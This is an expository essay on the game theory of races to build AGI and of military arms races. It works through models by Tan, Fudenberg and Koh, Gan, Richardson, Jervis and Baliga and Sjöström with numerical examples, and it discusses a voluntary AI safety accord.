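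A state's belief that its own AGI is safer than its rival's can make early deployment still more attractive. If it thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent, deploying first appears to reduce its expected loss by 5 percent of D, or 25. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state prefers to deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing. This motive grows with the size of the disaster it fears. Two states can both reason this way if each believes its own AGI is safer, although at most one of them can be right.

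Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make a developer post money that it loses if it deploys without a safety certificate. The penalty would have to equal 2D to make the developer choose as a planner who cares about both states would. Tan accepts that this is impossible if D is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum could still discourage some unsafe deployments. The second remedy is to share the prize, and in the example the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of it.

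### When firms can see each other stop

A firm deciding whether to stop also has to consider whether its rival will notice and follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose only when to stop, and every stop is permanent. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology and falls to zero once both have stopped. A firm should continue as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate. For example, if another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3 percent, the firm should continue if the risk of losing them is 2 percent but stop if it is 4 percent.

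When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the frontier, meaning the most advanced technology anyone reaches, ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where two equally advanced firms would stop if each thought the other was about to stop. Before that point, this belief would be false and would make a firm overestimate its gain from continuing. No equilibrium goes beyond the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

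In one of their examples, a firm's profits rise with its technology and its market share, and Hirshleifer's difference formula determines the market share. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises as the frontier advances. If technology had no effect on market shares, both firms would stop at a level of 1.0, with a total disaster risk of 22 percent. With competition for market share, the lower limit is 1.9 and the upper limit is 3.5, so the total risk is between 44 and 78 percent, even though each firm can see everything the other does.

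Slow detection can make matters worse because a firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the rival may cause a disaster in the meantime. If detection takes long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, though there are still others in which they stop. If detection is faster, and the dangers and competitive losses stay within certain bounds, firms always stop eventually. Each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may go past the upper limit, but the average overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

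In a second example, the hazard rate is 1 a year and the interest rate is 10 percent. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. Firms accept such long delays because stopping is worth so much to them. If they kept racing, they could expect a disaster within about a year.

Mistrust is a greater obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two years, there are three zones of trust:

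| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Firms always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or all race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust rises |

In the middle zone, a firm is willing to stop at the same time as its rival but not to stop first. In the top zone, it would stop first if it thought its rival was likely to keep racing. When each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

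These thresholds are low because the danger is great. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone disappears, and firms race to disaster unless each thinks the other is at least 38 percent likely to be rational. Firms that see only a moderate danger therefore need much more trust in each other's rationality to avoid racing.

Faster detection can also do harm at some levels of trust. Suppose each firm thinks the other is only 8 percent likely to be rational. If detection takes three years, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes one year, a firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Each firm then waits for the other to stop, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If detection takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow.

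All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If a powerful technology stayed dangerous after firms stopped improving it, they would face most of the risk whether or not they stopped, and only the additional risk from further progress would restrain them. A higher level of danger that did not depend on further progress could then prolong the race, because firms would have less of a future to protect.

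### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In the baseline of Gan's scenario, where the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months, three racing labs have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during the transition. A common rule could instead require every lab to devote the same share of its computing power to making its models more capable. If the rule aimed to maximise the labs' combined expected payoff, it would cut that share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. The transition would then take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

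Delay makes the labs safer only because they learn from safety research. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. But a slower lab also spends more months with dangerous models in use. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong this exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

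The labs go faster than they would under the rule for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. As in a patent race, part of its gain comes at its rivals' expense. Second, each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, since a catastrophe would also destroy its two rivals' future profits. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

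To measure their effects, Gan removes each force in turn:

| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both forces | 50% | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule, with neither force | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if the hazard externality is removed first. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including a better chance of the prize.

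The contest's share of the gap falls if the race is less dangerous. It averages 44 percent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, and the hazard externality explains more of the gap.

Publishing every discovery immediately would remove both the contest between labs and the hazard externality. All the labs would work from the same frontier, so each lab's research would expose them all to the same danger and bring the same benefits forward. Each lab would then weigh the whole hazard against the benefit of finishing sooner, as it would under a common rule. Gan leaves out an important objection, that foreign rivals could use the published discoveries too. Openness among three domestic labs might slow them down while helping a fourth lab abroad catch up.

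One lab slowing down on its own would reduce the risk much less than the common rule. If one lab cut its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible promises, but in Gan's model rivals may slow down, speed up or hardly react, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab receives.

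### Where the numbers fail

Gan's illustrative inputs include the 18 months, the 75 percent and several other figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. These inputs are judgments, not measurements. Gan sets the strength of the contest to produce the assumed 50 percent research share, so it isn't a measurement either. The model therefore can't show that real labs race because of the contest, only how strong the contest would have to be if everything else were correct.

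For some inputs, no strength of contest produces the assumed 50 percent:

| Input | Baseline | Calibration fails if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the race at full speed | 18 months | Below about 13 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Below about 11.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | Above about 49% |
| Part of the hazard that comes from having dangerous models in use | 50% | Above about 79% |

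Two of these failures lie within the range of forecasts that Gan cites. The shortest median forecast for the transition is 9 months. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, although the questions did not cover a race at full speed.

A failure does not mean that labs would stop racing. If the risk is below 11.8 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make labs devote more than 50 percent of their computing power to research, even without a contest. If the race is short and the contest stays at its baseline strength, labs devote the maximum of 95 percent. The prediction that labs will go faster than a common rule would allow is therefore more secure than the explanation of the race.

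The common rule is also best only from the labs' point of view. It ignores customers who would benefit from better AI and people outside the industry who would suffer in a catastrophe. These omissions have opposite effects, so the best speed for society could be faster or slower than the rule's. If the rule can delay the labs by at most 12 months, it lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent, so most of the safety gain behind the 69-month figure comes from a very long wait.

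### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the US President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and let an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

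Gan concludes that the risk of a disaster that strikes winners and losers alike will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Audits could lead labs to do more safety research, but the labs would respond by racing harder. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

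A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large benefit. The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, since its labs can't fail an audit or delay an AI model because of what an auditor finds. Real audits might do more than the model assumes, but they might also do less, because the companies have not promised any particular amount of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that audits could also show rivals that a company has really stopped. The accord does little to help with that, because it does not require companies to publish the results.

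### Pauses and calls to slow down together

Some AI laboratories paused parts of their work in 2026. This is consistent with models in which labs race despite the danger, because a short pause lowers a lab's expected payoff only slightly. In Gan's baseline, a lab that finishes one month after its two rivals has a 31.7 percent chance of the prize instead of 33.3 percent. Including the loss from waiting, its expected payoff falls by less than 3 percent. It should accept the delay if the delay raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 to 25.7 percent. A lab could therefore pause for a month whenever it found a serious problem and still race for the rest of the year.

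Pauses also differ from the permanent stops in Fudenberg and Koh's main model. They note that once a firm can resume, the upper limit on the frontier no longer holds. The threat of resuming might keep a race going longer, or it might persuade a rival to stop earlier. A temporary pause also doesn't refute Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not deter racers, because the winner would still take everything. A better test would be whether labs were still going more slowly long after the alarm had passed.

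Labs may also pause for other reasons, such as fixing their own security or avoiding legal trouble, and outsiders can't easily distinguish these pauses from responses to rivals. Outsiders also can't see how fast a lab would have gone without the pause.

Public calls for restraint are just as hard to interpret, including the support Hassabis and Amodei expressed for a joint pause and Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita thinks such calls need not be public-minded, because firms may want common rules that relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Companies might also hope to reassure the public or burden smaller rivals.

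Labs' support for a common rule, even if sincere, does not show which game they are playing. In the two-developer example, each developer prefers joint restraint to joint racing at every positive value of L, so both would sign an enforceable agreement. Without enforcement, however, a developer in the prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rival showed restraint.

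## Richardson's arms-race equations: action and reaction

Developers in the models so far choose how fast to go by weighing possible gains and losses, whereas states in Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race model react to each other's weapons. Richardson was a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during World War I. He published them in 1919, but they reached a wide audience only with his book *Arms and Insecurity* in 1960, seven years after his death.

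### Reaction, burden and grievance

Let x be the arms of state A and y the arms of state B. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each changes over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The burden coefficients a and b measure how much the cost of a state's existing arms slows further building. The grievances g and h are the rates at which each state would build arms even if neither had any, with negative values representing goodwill.

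To see whether the build-up levels off, hold B's arms at y. A then stops building when its own arms reach (ky + g)/a, so an extra unit of B's arms raises A's stopping point by k/a. In the same way, an extra unit of A's arms raises B's stopping point by l/b. If B adds one unit, A eventually adds k/a, and B responds with another kl/(ab). When that last number is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the process settles down. The condition for stability is therefore

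ab > kl.

Solving the equations gives the same answer. The solutions combine terms of the form e^(λt), where

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

If ab is greater than kl, both values of λ are negative, so any disturbance dies away and arms settle at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) for A and (ah + lg)/(ab − kl) for B. If ab is smaller than kl, one value of λ is positive, and arms can grow exponentially.

Suppose both states have a reaction of 1 and a grievance of 1, and start with no arms. If each has a burden of 2, both arms levels settle at (2 + 1)/(4 − 1) = 1. If each has a burden of 0.5, the product of the burdens is 0.25, which is less than the product of the reactions, 1, so both arms levels grow without limit.

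| Years | Arms of each, burden 2 | Arms of each, burden 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 295 |

Goodwill can prevent a runaway only if the states start with few enough arms. If the burden is 0.5 and each grievance is −1 instead of 1, the balance point is 2. Two states that start with 1.9 each disarm completely in about six years, while two that start with 2.1 each have almost doubled their arms by then.

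A third state can also upset a stable balance. Two states, each with a burden of 1.5 and a reaction of 1, are stable. If a third state with the same values joins them, the balance becomes unstable because each state now reacts to two rivals, and their combined effect of 2 exceeds the burden.

### A runaway that nobody chooses

Richardson's equilibrium is a point at which arms stop changing. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, it does not depend on anyone's choices, and both states might prefer to have fewer arms. A runaway occurs when the response to the rival's arms outweighs the burden, however large the arsenals become. It does not imply that each state has judged racing to be worthwhile. Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

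People usually do stop at some point, and the equations don't describe how. A critic told Richardson that infinite spending on arms suggested bankruptcy rather than war. Richardson replied that he knew of no arms race that had bankrupted a state, and that the strain of mutual threats could make war feel like a relief. He also argued that x should measure threats minus cooperation, with trade as a rough guide to cooperation. These answers don't identify the point at which a war would begin, and the model contains no decision to attack.

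The coefficients are also open to interpretation. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the coefficient *a* could represent fatigue, the speed at which a state adjusts to the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. States may also react deliberately. Smith writes that Michael Intriligator derived similar equations in 1975 from the best strategies of states preparing for a nuclear war.

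### Testing the equations

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of Europe's two opposing alliances from 1908 to 1914. If both sides have the same reaction k and burden a, adding the two equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h.

In an unstable race, total spending should therefore grow faster the larger it gets. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) gives the version of this equation that Richardson used for defence budgets. He thought the exponential growth in spending before the First World War supported his model. He also thought Europe had been close to a balance point in 1907 and 1908, and that a slightly smaller build-up might have prevented the war.

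The fit is weak evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other, because other processes produce the same growth. In the runaway example above, each state's arms follow dx/dt = 0.5x + 1. Two states that ignored each other would follow the same path if each one's arms industry used its size to win larger orders. Both sides might also have been responding to a third country. Smith calls this an identification problem, since we can't tell from total spending which explanation is right.

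Later researchers looked for a direct link between each country's spending and its rival's. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find little evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan looked like an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) notes that even for this pair, studies of military spending have not settled whether there was a race. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) describes similarly poor results for Greece and Turkey.

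A failed test doesn't necessarily refute Richardson's equations, because he never specified exactly what x and y measure. Researchers have to choose between budgets and numbers of weapons, pick an exchange rate and decide how quickly one state should respond to another. Their results are sensitive to these choices, so they can easily find a version that confirms what they already believed.

Domestic politics may explain some build-ups better than rivalry does. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas argued in 1990 that the histories of individual weapons often contradict the action-reaction account, and that countries mostly pursue their own aims in armaments policy. In statistical tests, a country's arms in one period usually predict its arms in the next very strongly, as Cockburn and Henderson found for drug companies' research budgets. Domestic inertia could explain this pattern in arms,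 but so could a slow response to a rival.

In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) points out that the United States expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without responding to any other power. In Richardson's terms, its reaction coefficient was zero. Huntington did not count this as an arms race, which he defined as a competitive peacetime increase in arms by two states or coalitions.

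### Do arms races lead to war?

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when it entered World War I, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". Richardson's own count supported this view less than his equations might suggest. He found that historians had mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, although he thought they might have missed some.

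The political scientist Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that arms races were very likely to end in war. Critics objected to his methods and his choice of cases. For example, if researchers count every pair of opponents in World War I as a separate case, that one war can dominate the results. Many scholars now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they disagree about whether the races cause wars or are only a symptom of the hostility that does.

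A correlation between arms races and war would not settle whether a state should arm. Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* distinguishes build-ups that are a state's best option from those that suit its situation badly. In the first case, a state may be right to arm even if this provokes a war, because staying weak would be worse. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* models states making a sequence of decisions and finds that an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and that the absence of one can sometimes lead to violence.

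### More weapons or better weapons

Huntington thought the danger of an arms race depended on whether states were building more of the weapons they already had (a quantitative race) or replacing them with better ones (a qualitative race).

He compared a quantitative race to a marathon. The side with more resources and determination eventually pulls ahead, and the other may attack before it falls too far behind. The cost rises every year, so governments stir up hostility towards the rival to persuade people to pay. A qualitative race is more like a series of hundred-yard dashes, because each new weapon makes older ones less valuable and gives the weaker side a fresh start.

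France and Britain ran such a race when armoured warships replaced wooden ones. In May 1861, France had 15 of these ironclads built or under construction and Britain had 7. By 1866, Britain had 19 and France 13. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, because the new ships replaced old ones instead of adding to them.

Huntington also argued that war is most likely early in a race, before the two sides get used to each other's increases. His list of races since 1840 appears to support this. The five that ended in war lasted three to seven years, while the seven that ended peacefully lasted six to 26. But four of the five began in 1934 and ended in World War II, so they are hardly independent. The direction of causation is also uncertain. The editors of a 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay suggested that states planning a war soon will build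 large numbers of existing weapons, while states that expect peace have time for long research projects.

Intriligator and Brito (1984) used a model of a missile war in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* and nearly reversed Huntington's ranking. They concluded that the growth of the American and Soviet arsenals in the 1960s and 1970s had made war less likely, but that a qualitative race could make a crisis less stable.

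A simplified example shows why larger arsenals might protect peace. Suppose a state is safe from attack if at least 100 of its missiles would survive to strike back, and each missile an attacker fires destroys half a missile on average. If both states have 100 missiles, only 50 would survive a surprise attack, so either side might be tempted to strike first. If both have 300, then 150 would survive and both states would be safe. If better guidance then lets each missile destroy 0.8 of a missile, only 60 of the 300 would survive, and each state would need 500 to be safe. A state that had already built 600 would still be safe, which is why Intriligator and Brito describe the larger arsenals as insurance against better weapons.

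Disarmament can be dangerous for the same reason if it takes two states from 300 missiles to 100. These conclusions depend on assumptions about what deters an attack. Under other assumptions, mutual reductions to a moderate level need not make war more likely. Huntington was also concerned with a different danger, the strain that growing forces put on a country, while Intriligator and Brito looked at whether enough weapons would survive a first strike.

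### Why a breakthrough is different

An arms race in Richardson's sense has no finish line. *Against racing to AGI* includes a clearly defined goal in its definition of a race, and notes that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Richardson's equations also have no term for a prize or for the probability of winning, so they can't represent a developer that speeds up because it is close to AGI.

They also make it hard for either state to stay ahead. In the runaway example, if A has 3 units of arms and B has 1, A initially adds 0.5 units a year and B adds 3.5, because B faces a larger rival and has a smaller burden of its own. After a year, the gap has shrunk from 2 units to about 0.45, although both arsenals are much larger. The laggard speeds up, as in Koubi's weapons race, whereas in Grossman and Shapiro's patent race the leader works harder. Two states with the same coefficients always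 move towards parity in Richardson's model, so neither can gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Huntington expected parity as well. He wrote that the fear of a rival's breakthrough had almost no basis in recent experience, because scientists in different countries tend to solve the same problem at about the same time. Even the American atomic monopoly lasted only four years. He added that a new weapon takes years to produce in quantity, which gives the other side time to learn about it and begin its own programme. This delay is a weaker safeguard for AI, because a developer with enough computing power can run many copies of a new system as soon as training ends.

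According to Smith, Intriligator and Brito themselves argued in 1999 that Richardson's approach no longer fits military technologies with increasing returns, where each further unit of effort achieves more than the last. A leader can then become more dominant, and its rivals may turn to other methods, such as terrorism. AI that speeds up AI research could have such returns.

### What reached models of AI

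Models of the race to AGI seem to rarely, if ever, use Richardson's equations. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the rivalry between the United States and China an arms race but analyses it as a preemption game. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a study of AI in cybersecurity, has an "arms race ratio" that uses a contest formula to compare how effective attackers' and defenders' investments are.

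The equations have a clearer descendant in finance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attackers and defenders who both use AI, and names the work of Richardson and of Intriligator and Brito as its direct antecedents. It has two linked equations and, like the goodwill example above, a boundary between starting points that lead to containment and those that lead to a runaway. However, its subject is financial security, not a race to build AGI.

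Richardson's idea of step-by-step matching is used more widely than his equations. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues, without equations, that when one state demonstrates a new military use of AI, its rivals feel pressure to match it. Armstrong and colleagues (2013) use "ratchet effect" for the gradual cuts in safety that rival teams might make in response to each other.

The payoffs in their model imply how large these cuts would be. Suppose two teams don't know their own capabilities, enmity is 1 and μ is 1.5. If both start at complete safety, which is 1, and each repeatedly makes its best response to the other's last choice, their safety falls to 0.90, then to 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78, and approaches 0.75. Near 0.75, each team responds to a cut with one about 60 percent as large. In Richardson's terms, k/a and l/b are both about 0.6, and their product of 0.36 is below 1, so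 the process is stable. Two teams that started at 0.5 would raise their safety towards 0.75, so the process isn't really a ratchet either. The danger in this model comes from the level of safety at which the teams settle, which can be very low even when the process is stable.

Other modellers have kept the idea that a rival's strength is harmful in itself. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how threatening the rival's capability is. They present the result as a prisoner's dilemma.

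Suppose ψ is 0.8 and a capability of x costs x²/2. Each unit of capability adds 1 to a state's security, so each state builds until its marginal cost reaches 1, at x = 1. Each then has a payoff of 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3. If both stopped at x = 0.2, each would get 0.02.

The rival's capability makes a state worse off but doesn't affect how much the state builds. Each state would choose 1 even if the other had nothing, so the race involves no action and reaction. To produce Richardson's pattern, the utility function would have to make extra capability more valuable when the rival is stronger, for example because each further step behind the rival does more harm than the last.

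## The security dilemma: how fear alone can start a race

Richardson's reaction coefficients measure how strongly a state responds to its rival's arms, but they don't explain why it responds. One explanation is fear. A state that wants nothing from its neighbours may still arm in case they attack, and its weapons then give them the same reason to arm.

### Threats that nobody intends

The political scientist John Herz named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He thought it arose because groups without a common government can't feel safe enough to stop acquiring power. He believed people had faced it throughout history and saw the Cold War as an extreme case.

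The British historian Herbert Butterfield made a similar argument in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a 1950 lecture. He wrote that people at war see only the enemy's sins, but historians often find later that both sides were partly right and caught in a "terrible predicament". Ordinary greed and stubbornness can be enough to cause such a predicament. Butterfield also doubted that good intentions would help much, because a leader knows that his own plans are peaceful and feels his own fear of the rival, but can't fully feel the rival's fear of him.

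For example, before World War I Britain needed a fleet strong enough to protect its imports, but the same fleet could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, Edward Grey objected that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its navy to use against Britain, but he argues that the British often overlooked the threat their own navy posed.

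### Why the same concession can help or harm

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* compares two explanations of how conflicts grow. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on the book, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarise both.

In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival to make it behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the first state decides that it was too lenient and threatens more. In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession for the same reason, but the rival concludes that its own threats worked and demands more. If the first state finally stands firm, the rival may doubt its resolve and may go far enough to start a war.

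A concession therefore calms a rival that is afraid but encourages one that wants to expand. Suppose a government values the results of its two options like this:

| Rival's motive | Government concedes | Government threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 20 | −30 |
| Expansion | −60 | 10 |

The government should concede only if it is more than 58 percent sure that the rival is afraid. Two advisers could agree on every number in the table and still recommend opposite policies if they disagree about the rival's motive. Jervis thought that spiral and deterrence theorists during the Cold War differed mainly over what the Soviet Union wanted.

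According to MIT OpenCourseWare, concessions are more dangerous when the rival is strong, when it knows its claim is illegitimate, or when it can use what it gains to take more. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Czech borderlands, which contained Czechoslovakia's main fortifications, and this made the rest of the country much easier to conquer.

Leaders often misjudge a rival's motives because they assume the rival knows theirs. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He suggested that any country claiming to be its target should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO would show that the Soviet Union was planning an attack.

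### Jervis's four worlds

In the stag hunt, two states can both disarm if each is sure that the other will. Jervis's 1978 article explains why it is hard for states to be sure. A government can't bind its successors, so a peaceful neighbour may become dangerous later. Leaders may also fail to consider restraint. In 1903, a British army memo discussed rival plans for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

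A state can more easily risk trusting a rival if it could survive being wrong. When American officials debated whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two features of military technology and geography. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. Suppose a state spends 100 on forces that could attack, and its neighbour can offset them by spending 50 on defence. If the first state then needs to spend another 25 to feel safe again, each response is half as large as the last and the build-up soon stops. If each side needs to spend 150 to offset every 100, the responses keep growing, as in Richardson's unstable case.

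The other feature is whether states can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defence. If they can, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and its neighbours will have some warning if it changes its plans. Together, the two features produce four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | Most dangerous: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Milder dilemma: most periods of history, when states had both forts and mobile armies |
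| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: missile submarines that an enemy could easily find | Safest: missile submarines that an enemy could not find |

Before World War I, most European leaders expected a short war in which whoever struck first would have a great advantage. This gave even a state that preferred peace a reason to attack first in a crisis. When war came, trenches and machine guns instead gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis concludes that Europe could have been in the safest world at the time if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had, but their mistaken beliefs were enough to make the situation dangerous.

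Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. A missile that can only destroy cities is defensive, because a state would use it only to retaliate. A system that protects cities can be offensive, because it might let its owner attack without fear of retaliation.

Missile submarines make the distinction clearer because they are poor at destroying other submarines. A state that wants to threaten its rival's submarines needs different equipment to find them. If that equipment works badly, both states are safe. If it works well, a peaceful state can show its intentions by not using it, but it can't be sure its rival will do the same.

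Land-based missiles can attack each other, so an increase on one side threatens the other. The danger depends on the number of warheads per missile. In the missile-war example for Intriligator and Brito's argument, an attacker that fired all 100 of its missiles destroyed only 50 of its rival's. If each missile carried ten equally effective warheads, the attacker could destroy all 100 of its rival's missiles by firing 20, and still have 80 left.

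### How a small doubt can spread

Jervis wrote in 1976 that spirals occur partly because leaders don't understand them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that leaders who understand the danger perfectly can still end up in an arms race.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets zero. A state that builds pays a cost c, which only that state knows, and gains μ if its rival has not built. A state that holds back while its rival builds loses d. If the rival builds with probability p, building is worth (1 − p)μ − c and holding back is worth −pd. A state should therefore build if

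c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose d is 100, μ is 4, and each state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80. Only the 5 percent of states with a cost below 4 build regardless of what their rival does. The others would hold back if they were sure their rival would too.

They can't be sure, because the rival might be one of the 5 percent. Against a 5 percent risk, building is worthwhile at any cost below 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.8, and 11 percent of states have costs that low. A state that works this out knows that the risk is at least 11 percent, so it should build at any cost below 14.6. The reasoning continues:

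| Step | Chance that the rival builds is at least | A state builds if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 11% | 14.6 |
| 3 | 18% | 21.5 |
| 4 | 27% | 29.8 |
| 5 | 37% | 39.7 |
| 6 | 50% | 51.7 |
| 7 | 65% | 66.0 |
| 8 | 82% | 83.2 |

No state has a cost above 80, so by the eighth step every state builds. This is the only equilibrium. Two states with costs of 70 each lose 70, although each would have lost nothing if neither had built. The same happens even when committed builders are rarer. If μ is 0.04, only one state in 2,000 would build whatever its rival did, but after 27 steps of the same reasoning every state builds.

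The doubt spreads only if enough states have costs just above each limit. Suppose 5 percent of states still have costs below 4, but all the others have costs between 40 and 80. No state has a cost between 4 and 8.8, so the reasoning stops at the first step. In one equilibrium, everyone except the 5 percent now holds back, but in another, everyone still builds.

Both states must also be uncertain about each other. If everyone knew that one state's cost was above 8.8, that state could hold back, and its rival would do the same unless the rival was one of the 5 percent.

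The example works only if governments follow eight steps of reasoning and expect their rivals to do the same, which is a lot to assume. It shows that fear can destroy cooperation even when no one makes a mistake, but it doesn't show that real arms races start this way.

### A race without a prize

States in Baliga and Sjöström's model may build even when they have nothing to gain by getting ahead, whereas firms in a patent race would spend nothing if the patent were worthless. A state with a cost of 70 would lose 66 if it built alone, but it builds because it could lose 100 by holding back.

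The prize spread can account for part of this motive, since it includes what a racer loses by coming second. But a Tullock contest for a single prize always has a loser, even if nobody spends anything, whereas neither state loses if both hold back.

The two firms in the worked patent-race example knew each other's costs and still raced, because each gained by going faster than a slow rival. But two states that wanted only safety could stop if each were sure that the other would, so inspections and reassurance could end their race. Jervis also suggests dividing a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats and each can check the other's behaviour before going further.

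### Promises and costly signals

The states could simply tell each other that they are peaceful. But every state wants its rival to hold back, so even one that plans to build has a reason to say this. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which such messages help. With the numbers from the first example, states divide into three groups:

| Cost of building | Share of states | Message | Action |
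|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15.2 | 19% | Conciliatory | Always builds |
| 15.2 to 28.7 | 17% | Threatening | Builds unless the rival also sends a threatening message |
| Above 28.7 | 64% | Conciliatory | Builds only if the rival sends a threatening message |

States in the middle group threaten to find out what their rival will do. If the rival sends a conciliatory message, both build. If it also threatens, each knows that the other is in the middle group and would rather not build, so neither does.

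In 44 percent of cases, neither state builds, whereas without messages both always build. When μ is 0.04, neither builds in about 90 percent of cases. Believing a conciliatory message is still risky, because in the first example 23 percent of the states that send one build anyway.

Baliga and Sjöström see similar behaviour in history. In 1912, Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany pause their battleship building. Baliga and Sjöström consider the proposal a sincere attempt to avoid a race, but Germany refused. In 1935, Hitler agreed to limit his navy to 35 percent of Britain's, although he didn't intend to keep the agreement.

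Andrew Kydd studied how states can show their motives by what they do. In his 1997 model, some states are "greedy" and want war, while others are "security seekers". Baliga and Sjöström point out that doubt can't spread in their sense with only these two types, because security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. When greedy states are more common, a state's initial choice of arms level can help its rival judge which type it is.

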